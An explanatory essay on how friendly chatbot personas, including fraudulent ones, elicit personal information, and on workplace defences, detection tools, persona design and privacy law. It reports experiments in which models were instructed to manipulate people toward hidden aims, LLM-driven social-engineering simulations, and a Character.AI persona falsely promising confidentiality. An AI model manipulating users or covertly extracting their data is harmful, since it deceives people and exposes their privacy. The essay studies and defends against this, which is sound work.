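Suppose the woman has found an office job. In her second month, someone friendly contacts her through the company's chat system and says he is from IT support. He might be a person or an LLM. He asks her to send him the code her phone shows when she logs in and to install a program so he can fix a fault. In passing, he also asks which software the payroll team uses. He writes well and knows her manager's name, so she has no obvious reason to doubt him.

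| His request | Calling the help desk | A fixed rule | A second person's approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| The login code | Stops it, if she calls | Stops it, if she follows the rule | No help, since she can send it alone |
| Installing a program | Stops it, if she calls | Stops it, if the rule covers software | Stops it, if her computer requires approval and the approver checks |
| The payroll software | Would expose him, but she is unlikely to call | No help, since few rules would cover it | No help |

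Separate-channel verification works against a chatbot posing as help desk staff because a convincing manner does not let it answer the help desk's phone. The employee has to find the number herself, for instance in the staff directory, because a number the chatbot gives her may reach an accomplice or another chatbot. She also needs to ask the help desk whether the colleague it claims to be made this request. Confirming only that someone with that name works there is not enough, since the chatbot could be using a real colleague's identity.

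The check works only if the employee calls the help desk. The advice on the card holder at Twente was to verify all requests, but two weeks later six of the 11 people who remembered the training ran the stranger's program. If people verify only when something seems wrong, the check still depends on suspicion. An organisation can avoid this by requiring a call for certain types of request, such as any request to install software, even if it seems genuine. These calls take time, and the help desk has to answer quickly enough for people to keep making them.

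There is less direct evidence for verification than its popularity suggests. Byrne, Putman and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating the Rise in Non-Institutional Digital Fraud*, come close to testing it in a laboratory experiment with very small businesses in Nigeria. They tried a technical way to authenticate messages from a digital finance platform alongside lessons on fraud. Well-timed lessons improved knowledge and increased trust in digital finance. An authentication tool spares people from judging how a message is written, but it works only for messages from organisations that have adopted it.

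A fixed rule is simpler than verification because it requires no investigation. If employees may never share a login code, it doesn't matter whether the person asking really is from IT support. The rule works only if real IT staff never ask for codes, since one genuine exception would teach employees that it is flexible. They also have to remember the rule, and may forget it as they would any other lesson. A rule built into the software, such as a block on unapproved programs, doesn't have to be remembered.

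A second person's approval helps when the action can wait and the approver judges it independently. It suits payments, new software and changes to someone's bank details. It adds little if the approver hears only the account of the person who received the request, because both would then be relying on the same false story. It cannot prevent that person from telling the requester something in conversation.

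Reporting usually comes too late to stop the request in hand, but it can protect everyone else he contacts. In the trial by Lain and colleagues, employees had a button for reporting suspicious emails, and they used it for 11,035 of the 117,864 fake ones, or 9.4 per cent. If each person who receives a message reports it with that probability, independently of the others, the chance of at least one report from n people is

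1 − (1 − 0.094)<sup>n</sup>

With 100 people, a report is almost certain. The chance of a report falls to about 39 per cent with five people and 9 per cent with only the woman. Somebody has to notice the deception to report it, but in a mass attack that person needn't be the one who is taken in.

Reports also arrived quickly, with about a tenth coming within five minutes of delivery and 30 to 40 per cent within half an hour. Employees kept reporting throughout the 15 months. Software sorted most of the reports, so the IT department had to check only about 1.5 emails a day by hand. Employees who received confirmation that they had caught a malicious email went on to report more.

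Attackers who use LLMs could weaken this defence. The researchers searched for similar emails to estimate how many real attacks the reports would have exposed, but an LLM can word every message differently. A chat or phone call may also leave no email to report. The company would then need to compare employees' descriptions of what the attacker wanted, which is harder to automate than matching text.

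### Facts that seem safe to share

None of these defences is likely to stop an employee from answering the question about payroll software, because the answer seems harmless and calling the help desk about it would feel excessive. But the answer could make a later pretext more convincing, for example when someone phones the payroll team claiming to be from the software's supplier. The DCSA leaflet warns defence contractors' staff that harmless-seeming details can add up in this way. Those staff at least have an employer who can tell them which subjects to avoid.

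The same problem arises when a chatbot helps someone with everyday tasks, but nobody has drawn up such a list for personal information. When the woman was looking for work, a rule against sharing her bank details or a scan of her passport would have protected those, but nothing she told Sam for her CV. A rule against mentioning her health would have made it harder for Sam to find work she could do sitting down.

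She could instead decide before each conversation what information the task requires. A CV, for instance, needs her experience but not her doctor's name. This would limit what she volunteers, but she would have to guess which facts matter, and Wang and colleagues found that people are poor at recognising what their writing reveals.

The workplace trials cannot show whether such a habit would help, because they measured single acts such as clicking a link, handing over a key or running a program. A helper chatbot may never ask for anything so distinct. Each answer reveals a little, so there may be no point at which a trained person would recognise an attack and apply a rule.

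The remaining workplace defences also depend on an organisation around the user. At home, the woman has no colleague to approve what she types and no security team to report to. Checking that a company is real doesn't protect her if that company misuses her answers, and with a companion chatbot there may be no outside party to call.

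## What can platforms and developers do during the conversation?

The woman has no help desk at home, but software could do part of its job. Developers can test a model before release, tools can warn her while she types, and persona designers can limit what a persona asks. Each protection needs someone willing to install it, and a fraudster who runs Sam will not add a warning to his own website. The warning has to come from the company that supplies the model, the platform that hosts the chatbot or a tool on the woman's computer.

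### Testing a model on volunteers

Developers can test how manipulative a model is by giving it a hidden aim and letting it talk to volunteers. Google DeepMind did this with Gemini 3 Pro. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) reports nine experiments on public policy, finance and health, with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India.

Participants gave an opinion on a scale from 0 to 100, for example on a policy or on how to divide money between two funds. Some then discussed it with the model for at least five rounds. The researchers instructed one version of the model to use manipulative tactics to pursue a hidden aim, and another to pursue it without deceiving anyone. A third group read cards with arguments for one side. Everyone then gave their opinion again and could act on it, for instance by giving up part of their bonus to support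 a cause. The researchers invented the causes, funds and food supplements.

The researchers looked for eight manipulative cues, such as appeals to guilt and false urgency. In the policy conversations, at least one cue appeared in 30.3 per cent of replies when the model was told to manipulate, and in 8.8 per cent when it was given only the hidden aim.

Using more cues did not reliably change more opinions. On policy, both versions of the model did better than the cards on three of the four measures, but neither did significantly better than the other. On finance, the manipulative version was better at strengthening opinions that people already held, but not at reversing them. On health, it reversed more opinions than the other version or the cards did. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less change of opinion, though the model may have used them when someone was already resisting.

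A developer who only counted cues such as guilt, fear and urgency could misjudge how much influence a model has. The developer would also miss Sam, who uses none of these cues when expressing sympathy and asking where the woman worked.

Another weakness of comparing a chat with a set of cards is that people may respond to the conversation itself as well as to the manipulation. Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) avoided this in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* by giving all 233 participants a chatbot. Participants considered imaginary purchases or emotional problems, each with one good option and three harmful ones. A neutral chatbot tried to help, a second secretly promoted a harmful option, and a third did the same but had a list of psychological tactics to draw on.

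| Result | Neutral | Hidden aim | Hidden aim and tactics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switched to a harmful option (purchases) | 28.3% | 61.4% | 59.6% |
| Switched to a harmful option (emotional problems) | 12.8% | 42.3% | 41.5% |
| Found the chatbot helpful (purchases) | 97.5% | 86.8% | 78.9% |
| Found the chatbot helpful (emotional problems) | 87.1% | 86.4% | 75.6% |
| Mentioned signs of a hidden motive (purchases) | 0% | 13.2% | 28.9% |
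| Mentioned signs of a hidden motive (emotional problems) | 2.5% | 8.1% | 9.7% |

The paper's abstract gives different figures for purchases, 35.8 per cent for the neutral chatbot and 62.3 per cent for the one with only a hidden aim, but the gap is large in both sets of figures. Adding the tactics did not lead more people to switch to harmful options than the hidden aim alone did, and with purchases the tactics seem to have made people more suspicious. A reviewer who searched a chatbot's instructions for manipulative tactics could therefore approve one that does just as much harm without them.

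Both teams measured opinions and choices, not disclosure. To test for elicitation, a developer would have to count what volunteers tell a persona and what they tell a plain version of the same model, as Zhan and colleagues did. The test would cover only the personas the developer had thought of. Operators add their own after release, and in *RealityTest* merely giving a model a role made it less candid about being an AI. Results from one country also may not hold in another. Akbulut and colleagues found that people in India responded significantly differently from people in the UK or the US in 22 of 24 comparisons. They did not test companionship or romance, where a persona probably matters most.

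### Reviewing chatbots that outsiders publish

Platforms that let outsiders publish chatbots can check each chatbot before listing it. According to Zhan and colleagues, these platforms include OpenAI's GPT Store, FlowGPT, Poe and character.ai. A reviewer could read the system prompt, which would expose an operator who had explicitly told the model to collect personal details.

People could not review every chatbot by hand. If each of the three million in OpenAI's store took ten minutes, one round of review would take 500,000 hours. Software would have to do most of the reviewing, perhaps by having an LLM play customers with different problems and count the chatbot's personal questions that are unrelated to the task. The platform would also have to repeat the test whenever an operator changed the instructions, since a chatbot could behave well only until it was approved.

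There is little published evidence on how many deceptive chatbots such reviews catch. The reviews also can't show what an operator does with the transcripts, and a fraudster can avoid them by running a downloaded model on a private website.

### Warning people before they send

A tool on the user's side works no matter who runs the chatbot. *Rescriber* (2024) describes a Chrome extension that highlights personal information in a message before the user sends it to ChatGPT. The user can replace a detail with a placeholder or something vaguer. If the placeholder appears in the reply, the extension restores the original detail. The woman could get a CV with her name at the top without the chatbot's operator receiving her name.

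Warnings like these seem to change what people send. For *Understanding Users' Privacy Reasoning and Behaviors During Chatbot Use*, Nezhad, Castro and Arroyo (2026) had ten computer science students draft emails and summarise documents in an imitation of ChatGPT, without telling them the study was about privacy. In the first session, the students focused on the tasks and showed little concern for privacy. In the second, a panel opened when they tried to send a message containing details such as names or addresses. It offered to remove each detail, make it more general or replace it with a fake one. The students then did more to protect the information, using the panel and also editing messages themselves.

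Everyone used the panel second, so practice may explain some of the change. The researchers had also written the texts and made sure the panel recognised every name and address in them, so the students had a more reliable detector than they would in real use.

*Disclose with Care* (Li, Xiao and Li, 2026), a larger experiment, tested what happens when people can edit a conversation afterwards. A chatbot interviewed 188 people about using AI in job interviews. One group could not change their answers, another could edit them freely, and a third got suggestions from an LLM that had searched the transcript for identifying details. The suggestions significantly reduced the personal information in the transcripts, and the answers stayed about as relevant and clear. People who edited without help sometimes added new disclosures.

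All three groups felt about equally in control of their privacy, so that feeling is a poor guide to how well protected someone is. Editing a message after sending it also works only if the operator is honest. A fraudulent Sam would receive each message as soon as the woman sent it and would have no reason to discard the original.

### How well the detectors work

A warning's usefulness is limited by how accurately the software behind it detects personal information. The main measures of accuracy are recall, the share of the personal information present that the detector finds, and precision, the share of its alerts that are correct.

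Detection tools are often worst at finding the most sensitive information. *REDACT* (2026), a multilingual benchmark, tested Presidio, a widely used Microsoft tool that relies heavily on fixed patterns and rules. Presidio found 7 per cent of the most sensitive information, compared with 74 per cent for GPT-4.1 and 77 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Presidio also found only 2 per cent of partially mentioned details and 7 per cent of disguised ones.

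If the detector is a large commercial model, the user has to send the text to another company to find out whether it is safe to send. A model small enough to run on the user's own device would avoid this. *Broad and Efficient PII Detection with Unified Labels* (Hsu and Berlin, 2026) describes a detector with 141 million parameters, far fewer than a chatbot's model has. With false alarms kept low, it had higher recall than larger detectors in 11 of 14 comparisons, or 9 of 14 using the benchmarks' original labels. But it detects only 12 kinds of identifier, such as passport and bank account numbers, so it could stop the woman from sending her passport number but would not flag her back injury or her twenty-six years at the warehouse.

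False alarms are common too. *Locale-Conditioned Few-Shot Prompting Mitigates Demonstration Regurgitation in On-Device PII Substitution* (2026) reports a test of OpenAI's privacy filter on 100 artificial samples. The filter's precision was about 62 per cent and its recall about 63 per cent, and dates made up 44.5 per cent of its false alarms. Someone writing a CV, which is full of dates, might soon start ignoring the warnings.

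Detectors tend to mistake the numbers in maths tutoring chats for identifiers, but context can help. According to *Utility-Preserving De-Identification for Math Tutoring* (2026), LLMs given the mathematical context of each message produced up to 90 per cent fewer false alarms than Presidio, with similar recall.

These scores also depend on what a test's creators counted as personal information. One benchmark labelled a code in the sentence "Don't forget to bring your YV9022888!" as a passport number, although the sentence doesn't mention a passport. Hsu and Berlin removed many such labels, so ignoring the code would count as an error under the original labels but not under theirs. They set their detector's threshold using 100,000 real chatbot conversations, because a detector can do well on a benchmark and still interrupt ordinary users constantly.

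Even a perfect detector of stated facts would not stop a model from working out the woman's age from when she left school.

### Judging the whole conversation

All these tools analyse what the user writes, but another kind of detector analyses what the other party is trying to do. Filters that check one message at a time do this poorly because a friendly question is harmless by itself. Gressel and colleagues tested three such filters, and none of them recognised any of the romance-baiting conversations. A detector has to connect messages across the conversation to detect that a series of questions is drawing out sensitive information, or that weeks of affection have led to a request for money.

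In *Personalized Attacks of Social Engineering in Multi-turn Conversations*, Kumarage, Johnson and colleagues (2025) built a detector of this kind and tested it on simulated chats. One LLM posed as a recruiter, a funding agency or a journalist, and another played the target, with a personality the researchers chose. They instructed the first LLM to extract sensitive information in 900 of the 1,350 conversations and gave it no such aim in the other 450.

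The detector uses small models to examine separate questions, such as which tactics the stranger is using and whether those tactics exploit the target's personality. A more powerful model then combines their findings and decides. The detector was right 81 per cent of the time, compared with 68 per cent for the best existing system and 67 per cent for an OpenAI model that had seen one malicious and one harmless example.

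The existing detectors relied too much on the disclosure of sensitive information. They performed worst on conversations in which the stranger had gained some trust but not yet obtained much information, which is when a warning would be most useful. Failed attempts were easier to detect because the stranger kept repeating blunt requests.

The researchers also helped the new detector by telling it the target's personality. A real product would have to infer this from the user's behaviour, so it would compile a sensitive profile in order to protect the user's privacy. The chats were also short, whereas romance-baiting gangs may spend weeks on a victim.

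An accuracy of 81 per cent would produce far too many false alarms if most conversations are innocent. The share of alerts that are correct is

r × m ÷ [r × m + f × (1 − m)]

where m is the share of conversations that are malicious, r is the share of those that the detector catches and f is the share of innocent conversations that it wrongly flags. Suppose that one conversation in 1,000 is malicious and that the detector is right 81 per cent of the time about both kinds. In 100,000 conversations it would catch 81 of the 100 malicious ones and flag 18,981 innocent ones, so only about one alert in 235 would be correct. For half of the alerts to be correct, it could flag no more than about one innocent conversation in 1,200.

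A tool that raises many false alarms could still be useful if it did something mild, such as suggesting that the woman call the company before she uploads her passport. Blocking the conversation would be much harder to justify.

Where the detector runs determines what evidence it has and how a fraudster can avoid it.

| Where it runs | What it can examine | When it fails |
|---|---|---|
| The user's browser or phone | Both sides of the conversation | The user has not installed it, or is using an app it cannot read |
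| The platform that hosts the chatbot | The conversation and the system prompt | The operator uses a private website |
| The company that supplies the model | The same, and patterns across an operator's many conversations | The operator runs a downloaded model |

Only the first option works against an operator who controls everything else, but it has the least evidence behind it. It cannot read the system prompt, and an honest careers chatbot would ask many of the same questions as a dishonest one. This option might flag an early request for a passport scan, but it would have little basis for flagging Sam's question about how long the woman was in her last job.

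### Making the persona less humanlike

Companies that run chatbots openly can also change the persona by dropping the human name, the claims to have feelings and the invented confidences. According to *Can Generative AI Chatbots Emulate Human Connection?*, a review of research on relationships with chatbots, people worry less about privacy and are more willing to share personal information when a chatbot seems more humanlike.

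However, a less humanlike persona does not always reduce disclosure. *Anthropomorphic technology in everyday life* notes that humanlike features sometimes make people disclose less to counselling chatbots. The students in the drinking experiment also admitted to more when the chatbot gave stock replies. With a plainer Sam, the woman might say less about her career but more about something she is ashamed of.

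Removing only a chatbot's warmth would probably do little to reduce how much sensitive information people disclose. In the month-long trial by Kirk and colleagues, people were almost as comfortable sharing personal thoughts with a cold chatbot as with a relationship-seeking one.

Coldness also has a drawback for people who want support. *AI as a Therapist, Companion, and Romantic Partner* describes emerging research suggesting that conversational AI sometimes helps with loneliness, although the studies of companionship mostly observed users or asked about their experiences rather than randomly assigning them to a chatbot. Kleinert and colleagues suggest that AI that is good at emotional conversation could help people who are waiting for therapy or have little access to it. These people may need to talk about the same things that a privacy tool would discourage them from mentioning.

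A company could keep the sympathy and remove the features that misrepresent what the chatbot is. Sam can acknowledge that night shifts are hard on the back without claiming to have worked them.

### Reminding people that they are talking to an AI

Some US states now require companion chatbots to give regular reminders that they are not human. *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025) argues more generally that systems that invite intimate disclosure should make clear that the chatbot is not a person and has no feelings.

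In a February 2026 opinion paper, Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo argue that reminding people a chatbot isn't human could encourage them to confide more, since that is often why they confide in it (summarised in UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they're talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful*). Confiding tends to strengthen attachment, which the reminders are supposed to prevent. *Ask the expert*, an interview with Campos-Castillo (Higley, 2026), also reports the concern that reminders could increase the privacy risks of sharing personal information.

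In terms of the privacy calculus, a reminder that the chatbot is not human lowers the social risk users perceive without drawing attention to the data risk. But Laestadius and Campos-Castillo stress that people attached to chatbots already know the chatbots are not human, which weakens this argument. If they are right, a reminder gives these users no new reason to confide, and would have to work by bringing to mind something they usually ignore.

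Knowing that a chatbot is artificial does not seem to prevent attachment. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (Namvarpour, Chang and Razi, 2026) analyses 3,930 Reddit posts relevant to teenagers' use of companion chatbots. Users described guilt, grief and a sense of obligation towards companions they knew to be artificial. People who post about a chatbot are probably more attached to it than most users, so the posts show that such feelings are possible but not how common they are.

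The best experimental evidence on disclosure comes from testing labels at the start of a conversation. In the second study by Kleinert and colleagues, 334 people exchanged answers to personal questions with a partner labelled as either an AI or a human. Those who saw the AI label wrote about 8 per cent less (an average of 182 words, against 198) and felt less close to their partner. The share of their words that concerned themselves, their emotions or other people was almost the same, so the label seems to have made people write less, but not less personally.

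That experiment compared people who thought their partner was an AI with people who thought it was human, so it is weak evidence about the effect of reminding someone who already knows. According to PsyPost, in the much smaller experiment in which people wrote more to a "human" chatbot, most of the 22 participants suspected that both partners were chatbots, but they still disclosed more to the one with a human name and introduction. If the persona works even on people who suspect they are talking to a chatbot, a line of text saying that Sam is an AI may not undo its effect.

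Reminders that a chatbot isn't human can also hurt. Laestadius and Campos-Castillo warn that telling isolated people their only source of support isn't human could make them feel more alone and, in extreme cases, contribute to suicidal thoughts. They want research on when to send reminders and when to pause them. They argued from related findings and didn't test reminders, so the size of this risk is unknown.

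A reminder could instead address the data risk by telling the woman which company will keep her answers and who else may see them. This fits the problem better, but the Dutch shoppers who had just read a warning against disclosing personal information disclosed no less than the others.

### Limiting personal questions

The most direct change to a persona is to stop it from asking for information it doesn't need. PsyPost's *Psychologists pinpoint the conversational mechanisms that help humans bond with AI* describes an experiment in which people readily shared personal details when a chatbot asked deeper questions. In the trial by Zhan and colleagues, the benign chatbot seldom asked personal questions and collected almost no personal data.

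A complete ban on personal questions would make many chatbots worse and some dangerous. A health chatbot that suggests a painkiller without asking what else the person takes could cause serious harm. Sam cannot recommend suitable jobs without asking what work the woman can do. A more workable rule would allow a personal question only when the answer could change the advice. It would also require the chatbot to say why it is asking and to accept a refusal without asking again.

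The company that supplies the model could train it to follow this rule even when an operator instructs otherwise. The model would still have to judge which questions are relevant, and a dishonest operator could choose a task that makes almost any question relevant. Stated reasons are also easy to invent, and Zhang and colleagues included misleading ones among the tactics they tested.

The rule would do nothing about what people volunteer. Sam never had to ask about the woman's back.

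## When does a friendly persona become unlawful manipulation?

A company can adopt such a rule voluntarily, but one that earns money from the answers has a reason not to. Whether the law would stop that company depends on when friendliness becomes manipulation. Philosophers usually judge this by how a person came to a decision, but most laws that apply to chatbots depend on things a regulator can check more easily, such as a false statement or a missing notice.

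### Persuasion and manipulation

*A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) defines manipulation by how an output influences people, not by the outcome. An AI's output is rationally persuasive if it is likely to change what people do, believe or prefer by giving them relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence. It is manipulative if it is likely to do so by exploiting biases and mental shortcuts or by misrepresenting information, in ways that weaken people's ability to decide for themselves.

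They also distinguish process harm, the damage manipulation does to a person's autonomy whatever happens next, from outcome harm, which follows from the decision the person makes. Someone tricked into revealing her age to a company that never uses it suffers only process harm. Honest persuasion can also cause outcome harm, for example if good arguments convince someone to give a child a nutritious meal that contains something the child is allergic to.

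Answering a question is an action, so the definition covers disclosure. In the first case, a warm careers assistant asks a user only for the information a CV needs. El-Sayed and colleagues think that even this carries some risk of process harm, because an AI that builds rapport can give the false impression that it has feelings. But the user has a good reason to answer, and would probably still do so knowing everything the company knew. The assistant's sympathy makes the conversation more pleasant but doesn't replace the user's own reasons for answering.

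A companion app that asks a user about her childhood because the answers help to sell advertising is harder to classify. It may never say anything false, but she doesn't know why it is asking. A useful test is whether knowing the reason would have changed her answer. The case for calling it manipulation is stronger if the app first tells her about an invented childhood of its own, because that misrepresents what it is and exploits her habit of confiding in those who confide in her.

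One definition of manipulation quoted in the paper requires the influence to be intentional and covert, whereas the paper's own definition requires only that the output be likely to have the effect. If the extra data is only a by-product of a popular persona, the company could be manipulating people under the paper's definition but not under the quoted one.

The fake recruiter is the easiest case. It misrepresents why it is asking, so it manipulates the woman even if all its questions are relevant and its CV advice is excellent.

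One reply is that many users want a warm persona and know what they are getting. El-Sayed and colleagues point out that people willingly let fitness and study coaches influence their motivation. Someone who picks a chatbot romantic partner from a menu knows that the affection is a performance, and would have little use for a companion without it. Forbidding such personas would hardly respect these users' autonomy.

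This is a good defence of the persona but a weaker defence of what the company does with the conversation. Someone who chooses an affectionate companion has not necessarily agreed to let its maker sell the chats. People's choices are also an imperfect guide to what is good for them. In the month-long trial by Kirk and colleagues, some users came to want the chatbot more while liking it less.

According to the paper, persuasion and manipulation are hard to separate in practice. Its example is a fitness coach who cites the proven benefits of exercise and also shames a client about their body. A chatbot can both persuade and manipulate in a single reply.

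### What companies keep and use

Assistants can use the same information to serve both the user and advertisers. In *AI Chatbots Are Building an ‘Algorithmic Self-Portrait’ of You* (Yildirim, 2026), Gizmodo describes a study of ChatGPT's "memories", the notes it keeps about users between conversations. Eighty people donated their chat histories, 65 of which contained a total of 2,050 notes. ChatGPT had created or updated 96 per cent of these without an explicit request, and 52 per cent contained information about psychological states such as emotions, beliefs and intentions.

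The notes help ChatGPT give better answers, so they are not in themselves evidence of manipulation. But OpenAI can also use them to personalise the advertisements it introduced in February 2026, for users who have that setting on. OpenAI says advertisers cannot see the conversations or memories, and advertisements do not influence the replies. When ChatGPT asks a user about her plans, she therefore can't tell from the question whether her answer will serve her, an advertiser or both.

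According to Enforcement Tracker, a database of European privacy fines, Replika is a companion that users can set up as a friend, therapist, romantic partner or mentor, and its maker, the US company Luka, uses their conversations to continually improve the model behind it. In February 2023, Italy's data-protection regulator ordered Luka to suspend the service there, citing risks to children, according to Insurance Journal's *Italy’s Data Watchdog Fines AI Company Replika’s Developer $5.6 Million* (2025).

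On 10 April 2025 the regulator fined Luka €5 million. It found that Luka had not identified a legal basis for its uses of personal data by the time of the suspension, according to the European Data Protection Board's summary of the case. The privacy policy referred to contracts, consent and legal authorisation without specifying which applied to which use, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Data Protection Authority fined Replika chatbot provider Luka EUR 5 million*. Luka had also said minors could not use Replika but had no way of checking ages, and the checks it added later were still deficient.

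The regulator acted against Luka over its paperwork and its treatment of children, and did not find that Replika's affection manipulated anyone. The case was still open when the regulator published its press release, which mentions a pending court challenge and a new inquiry into how Luka trained the model. Borsa Italiana reported that in July 2026 the regulator fined Character.AI's maker €158,000 on similar grounds, including poor information for users.

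### The sale of Character.AI's chats

Users of Character.AI typically spend two hours a day talking to invented characters. The company filed for bankruptcy in October 2026 and put its app, models and users' chat histories up for sale. Those histories come from more than 21 million US accounts, including more than 2.1 million registered to minors, according to the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Opposes Asset Sale of Character.AI Amid Child Safety Concerns* (2026).

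A company called Smirks and Pangs Acquisition made the opening bid of $10 million. Hong (2026), in *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday*, reports that the company had existed for one day when Character.AI selected it. Character.AI tried to keep the bidder's backer, the investment firm Octave Advisors, secret until the judge required a name, according to *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* (Harrison Dupré, 2026).

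The same bidder won the auction with a bid that the company values at over $32 million in cash and other consideration (*Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction*, 2026). The cash part is $24.7 million, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). As of 5 December the court had not approved the sale, and a hearing was due on 7 and 8 December.

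Character.AI denies that it is selling user data to a data buyer. It says the chats are moving with the platform so that people can keep using their accounts, and that the sale excludes the accounts and data of users under 18. If the company identifies those users by their registered age, the exclusion will miss children who lied about their age.

A coalition of 42 attorneys general opposed the sale before the auction, objecting that the opening bidder would have no duty to keep the existing privacy protections. *AG Rayfield Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character AI Users’ Private Chats* (Duncan, 2026) adds that the bidder would not have to honour requests to delete data. Sydney Saubestre of the Center for Democracy and Technology disagrees in *DOJ raises privacy concerns over potential sale of Character.AI chats* (Smalley, 2026), saying that the old privacy policy would bind the buyer,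 who could change its practices if users consented, perhaps in return for incentives. The company says in its announcement that the buyer is committed to high privacy standards, but sets out no binding terms there.

The personas themselves made misleading claims to users about their privacy. The US Trustee Program, the part of the Justice Department that oversees bankruptcies, told the court that when users asked, the chatbot promised not to share their chats "without your explicit permission". In *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data*, Jones (2026) quotes a character posing as a therapist, which told consumer groups testing the service that anything they shared "stays just between you and me".

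The company's privacy policy, updated on 1 July while the company was looking for a buyer, permitted the transfer of personal information if the business changed ownership. Users who asked the character about privacy therefore got a more comforting answer than they would have found in the policy. This could have happened without the company planning it, because a model playing a therapist will tend to promise confidentiality, as real therapists do.

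Bankruptcy courts regularly allow companies to sell customer data. Since 2005, US law has provided for a consumer privacy ombudsman to advise the court on such sales, as Bloomberg Government's *DNA Data of 15 Million People Up for Sale After 23andMe Demise* explains. Character.AI's case has had one since 18 November. The wording of the privacy policy matters a great deal. When the cryptocurrency lender Celsius planned to sell data on about 600,000 customers, it argued that it needed no ombudsman because the sale would comply with its existing policy, according to *Data Privacy in Bankruptcy* (2025).

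Deleting the chats would not necessarily remove their contents from Character.AI's models. The company trains its models on users' conversations, and Jones notes that a model can retain personal information from its training data. The attorneys general cite cases in which the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer-protection agency, required companies to do more than delete data. In 2022, for example, the FTC required WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, to destroy models and algorithms built on data it had improperly collected from children under 13.

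### What each law covers

No single law bans using a friendly persona to obtain personal information. Several laws cover parts of the problem, and they differ in whether they require proof of harm.

| Law | In force since | What breaks it | Proof of harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act (US) | 1999 | Lying to a bank or its customers to get customers' financial information | Not needed |
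| Telephone Records and Privacy Protection Act (US) | 2007 | Lying to a phone company or its customers to get phone records | Not needed |
| FTC Act (US) | 1938, for deception | Deceptive or unfair business practices | Needed for unfairness, not for deception |
| General Data Protection Regulation (EU) | May 2018 | Unlawful, unfair or excessive use of personal data | Not needed for a fine |
| AI Act, manipulation ban (EU) | February 2025 | Manipulative techniques that distort a decision | Significant harm, or a reasonable likelihood of it |
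| AI Act, disclosure duty (EU) | August 2026 | Failing to tell people that they are dealing with an AI | Not needed |
| SB 243 (California) | January 2026 | Missing notices and safety measures on companion chatbots | Needed for a user to sue |

The two US pretexting laws protect particular records. If the fake recruiter asked for the woman's bank details, supposedly to set up her pay, the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act could apply. Neither law would cover information about her employer, her age or her back injury, whatever lie the recruiter told to get it.

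The FTC Act is broader. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their decisions, and the FTC does not have to prove intent. A persona that promises secrecy seems to meet that test when the company behind it keeps the chats and can sell them. The company could reply that Character.AI's users know the characters are fictional, but a user who asks a character about privacy may reasonably think they are asking about the real service.

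Leaving out important information can also be deceptive, so the FTC could in principle act against the companion app that hides why it asks. In September 2025, the FTC ordered seven companies, including OpenAI and Character.AI's maker, to explain how they run their companion chatbots and use what people tell the chatbots. The inquiry did not accuse any of the companies of breaking the law.

The EU's AI Act comes closest to banning manipulation itself, but it requires more than the definition by El-Sayed and colleagues. The technique must be subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive. It must also appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision, lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and cause or be reasonably likely to cause significant harm. In the paper's terms, the ban requires both process harm and outcome harm. The fake recruiter could meet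 all these conditions if the woman lost her savings. The companion app probably would not if the only result was better-targeted advertising.

A separate part of the Act requires providers to design chatbots so that people know they are dealing with an AI, unless that is already obvious. Sam could comply by introducing itself as an AI careers assistant. The duty does not require Sam to say who wants the answers or why.

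The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) addresses that omission more directly. It requires a company to say why it collects personal data, not to reuse the data for incompatible purposes, and to collect only what it needs. The last requirement resembles the rule that a chatbot should ask only questions that could change its advice. Facts that a model infers about an identifiable person are also personal data, so the regulation covers the woman's estimated age as well as what she said. Her back injury is health data, which a company can use only on special grounds such as explicit consent.

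These rules fit the careers assistant better than the companion app, because a CV requires a limited set of facts. A company whose app is meant to offer friendship can argue that almost any question is necessary. Regulators could still object if the company used the answers for advertising without a valid legal basis, or if the persona misled people about what would happen to their answers. The regulation also requires companies to treat people fairly, a principle broad enough to cover a misleading manner. datepersonale.md's *Administrative fine of 5 million euros* lists the article containing that principle among those Luka breached, but the same article also requires companies to be lawful and transparent, and the findings against Replika mainly concern those two requirements.

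US state laws on companion chatbots are mostly about safety and disclosure. California's SB 243 requires operators to tell users that the chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person might think it was human, and to have a procedure for conversations about suicide. Operators must also give users they know to be minors a reminder at least every three hours. The law does not apply to bots used only for customer service, so it might not cover the careers assistant. A New York law in force since November 2025 requires reminders for adults too.

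Neither state law limits what a companion chatbot may ask or how its maker may use the answers, and it is unclear how well reminders work. Chatbot safety laws in several more states take effect on 1 January 2027, according to AiSeek's *42 state AGs move to block sale* (2026). Character.AI expects to complete its sale the day before. The attorneys general argue that the platform cannot be sold without the safeguards that state laws require.

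### Where enforcement falls short

A company can avoid most of these laws by making sure its persona never lies. The companion app could answer questions about privacy accurately, admit to being an AI and still spend an hour asking about the woman's childhood. In the US, the FTC would have to show that the app's manner or its silence about advertising misled her, or that the practice was unfair. Unfairness requires a substantial injury that she could not reasonably have avoided and that is not outweighed by benefits to others. The company would reply that she could have read the policy or closed the app.

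Harm is also difficult to prove in an individual case. Suppose a share p<sub>1</sub> of people make a harmful choice after talking to a manipulative chatbot, and a share p<sub>0</sub> do so after talking to a neutral one. Among those who made the harmful choice with the manipulative chatbot, the share who would not have made it with the neutral one is at least

(p<sub>1</sub> − p<sub>0</sub>) ÷ p<sub>1</sub>

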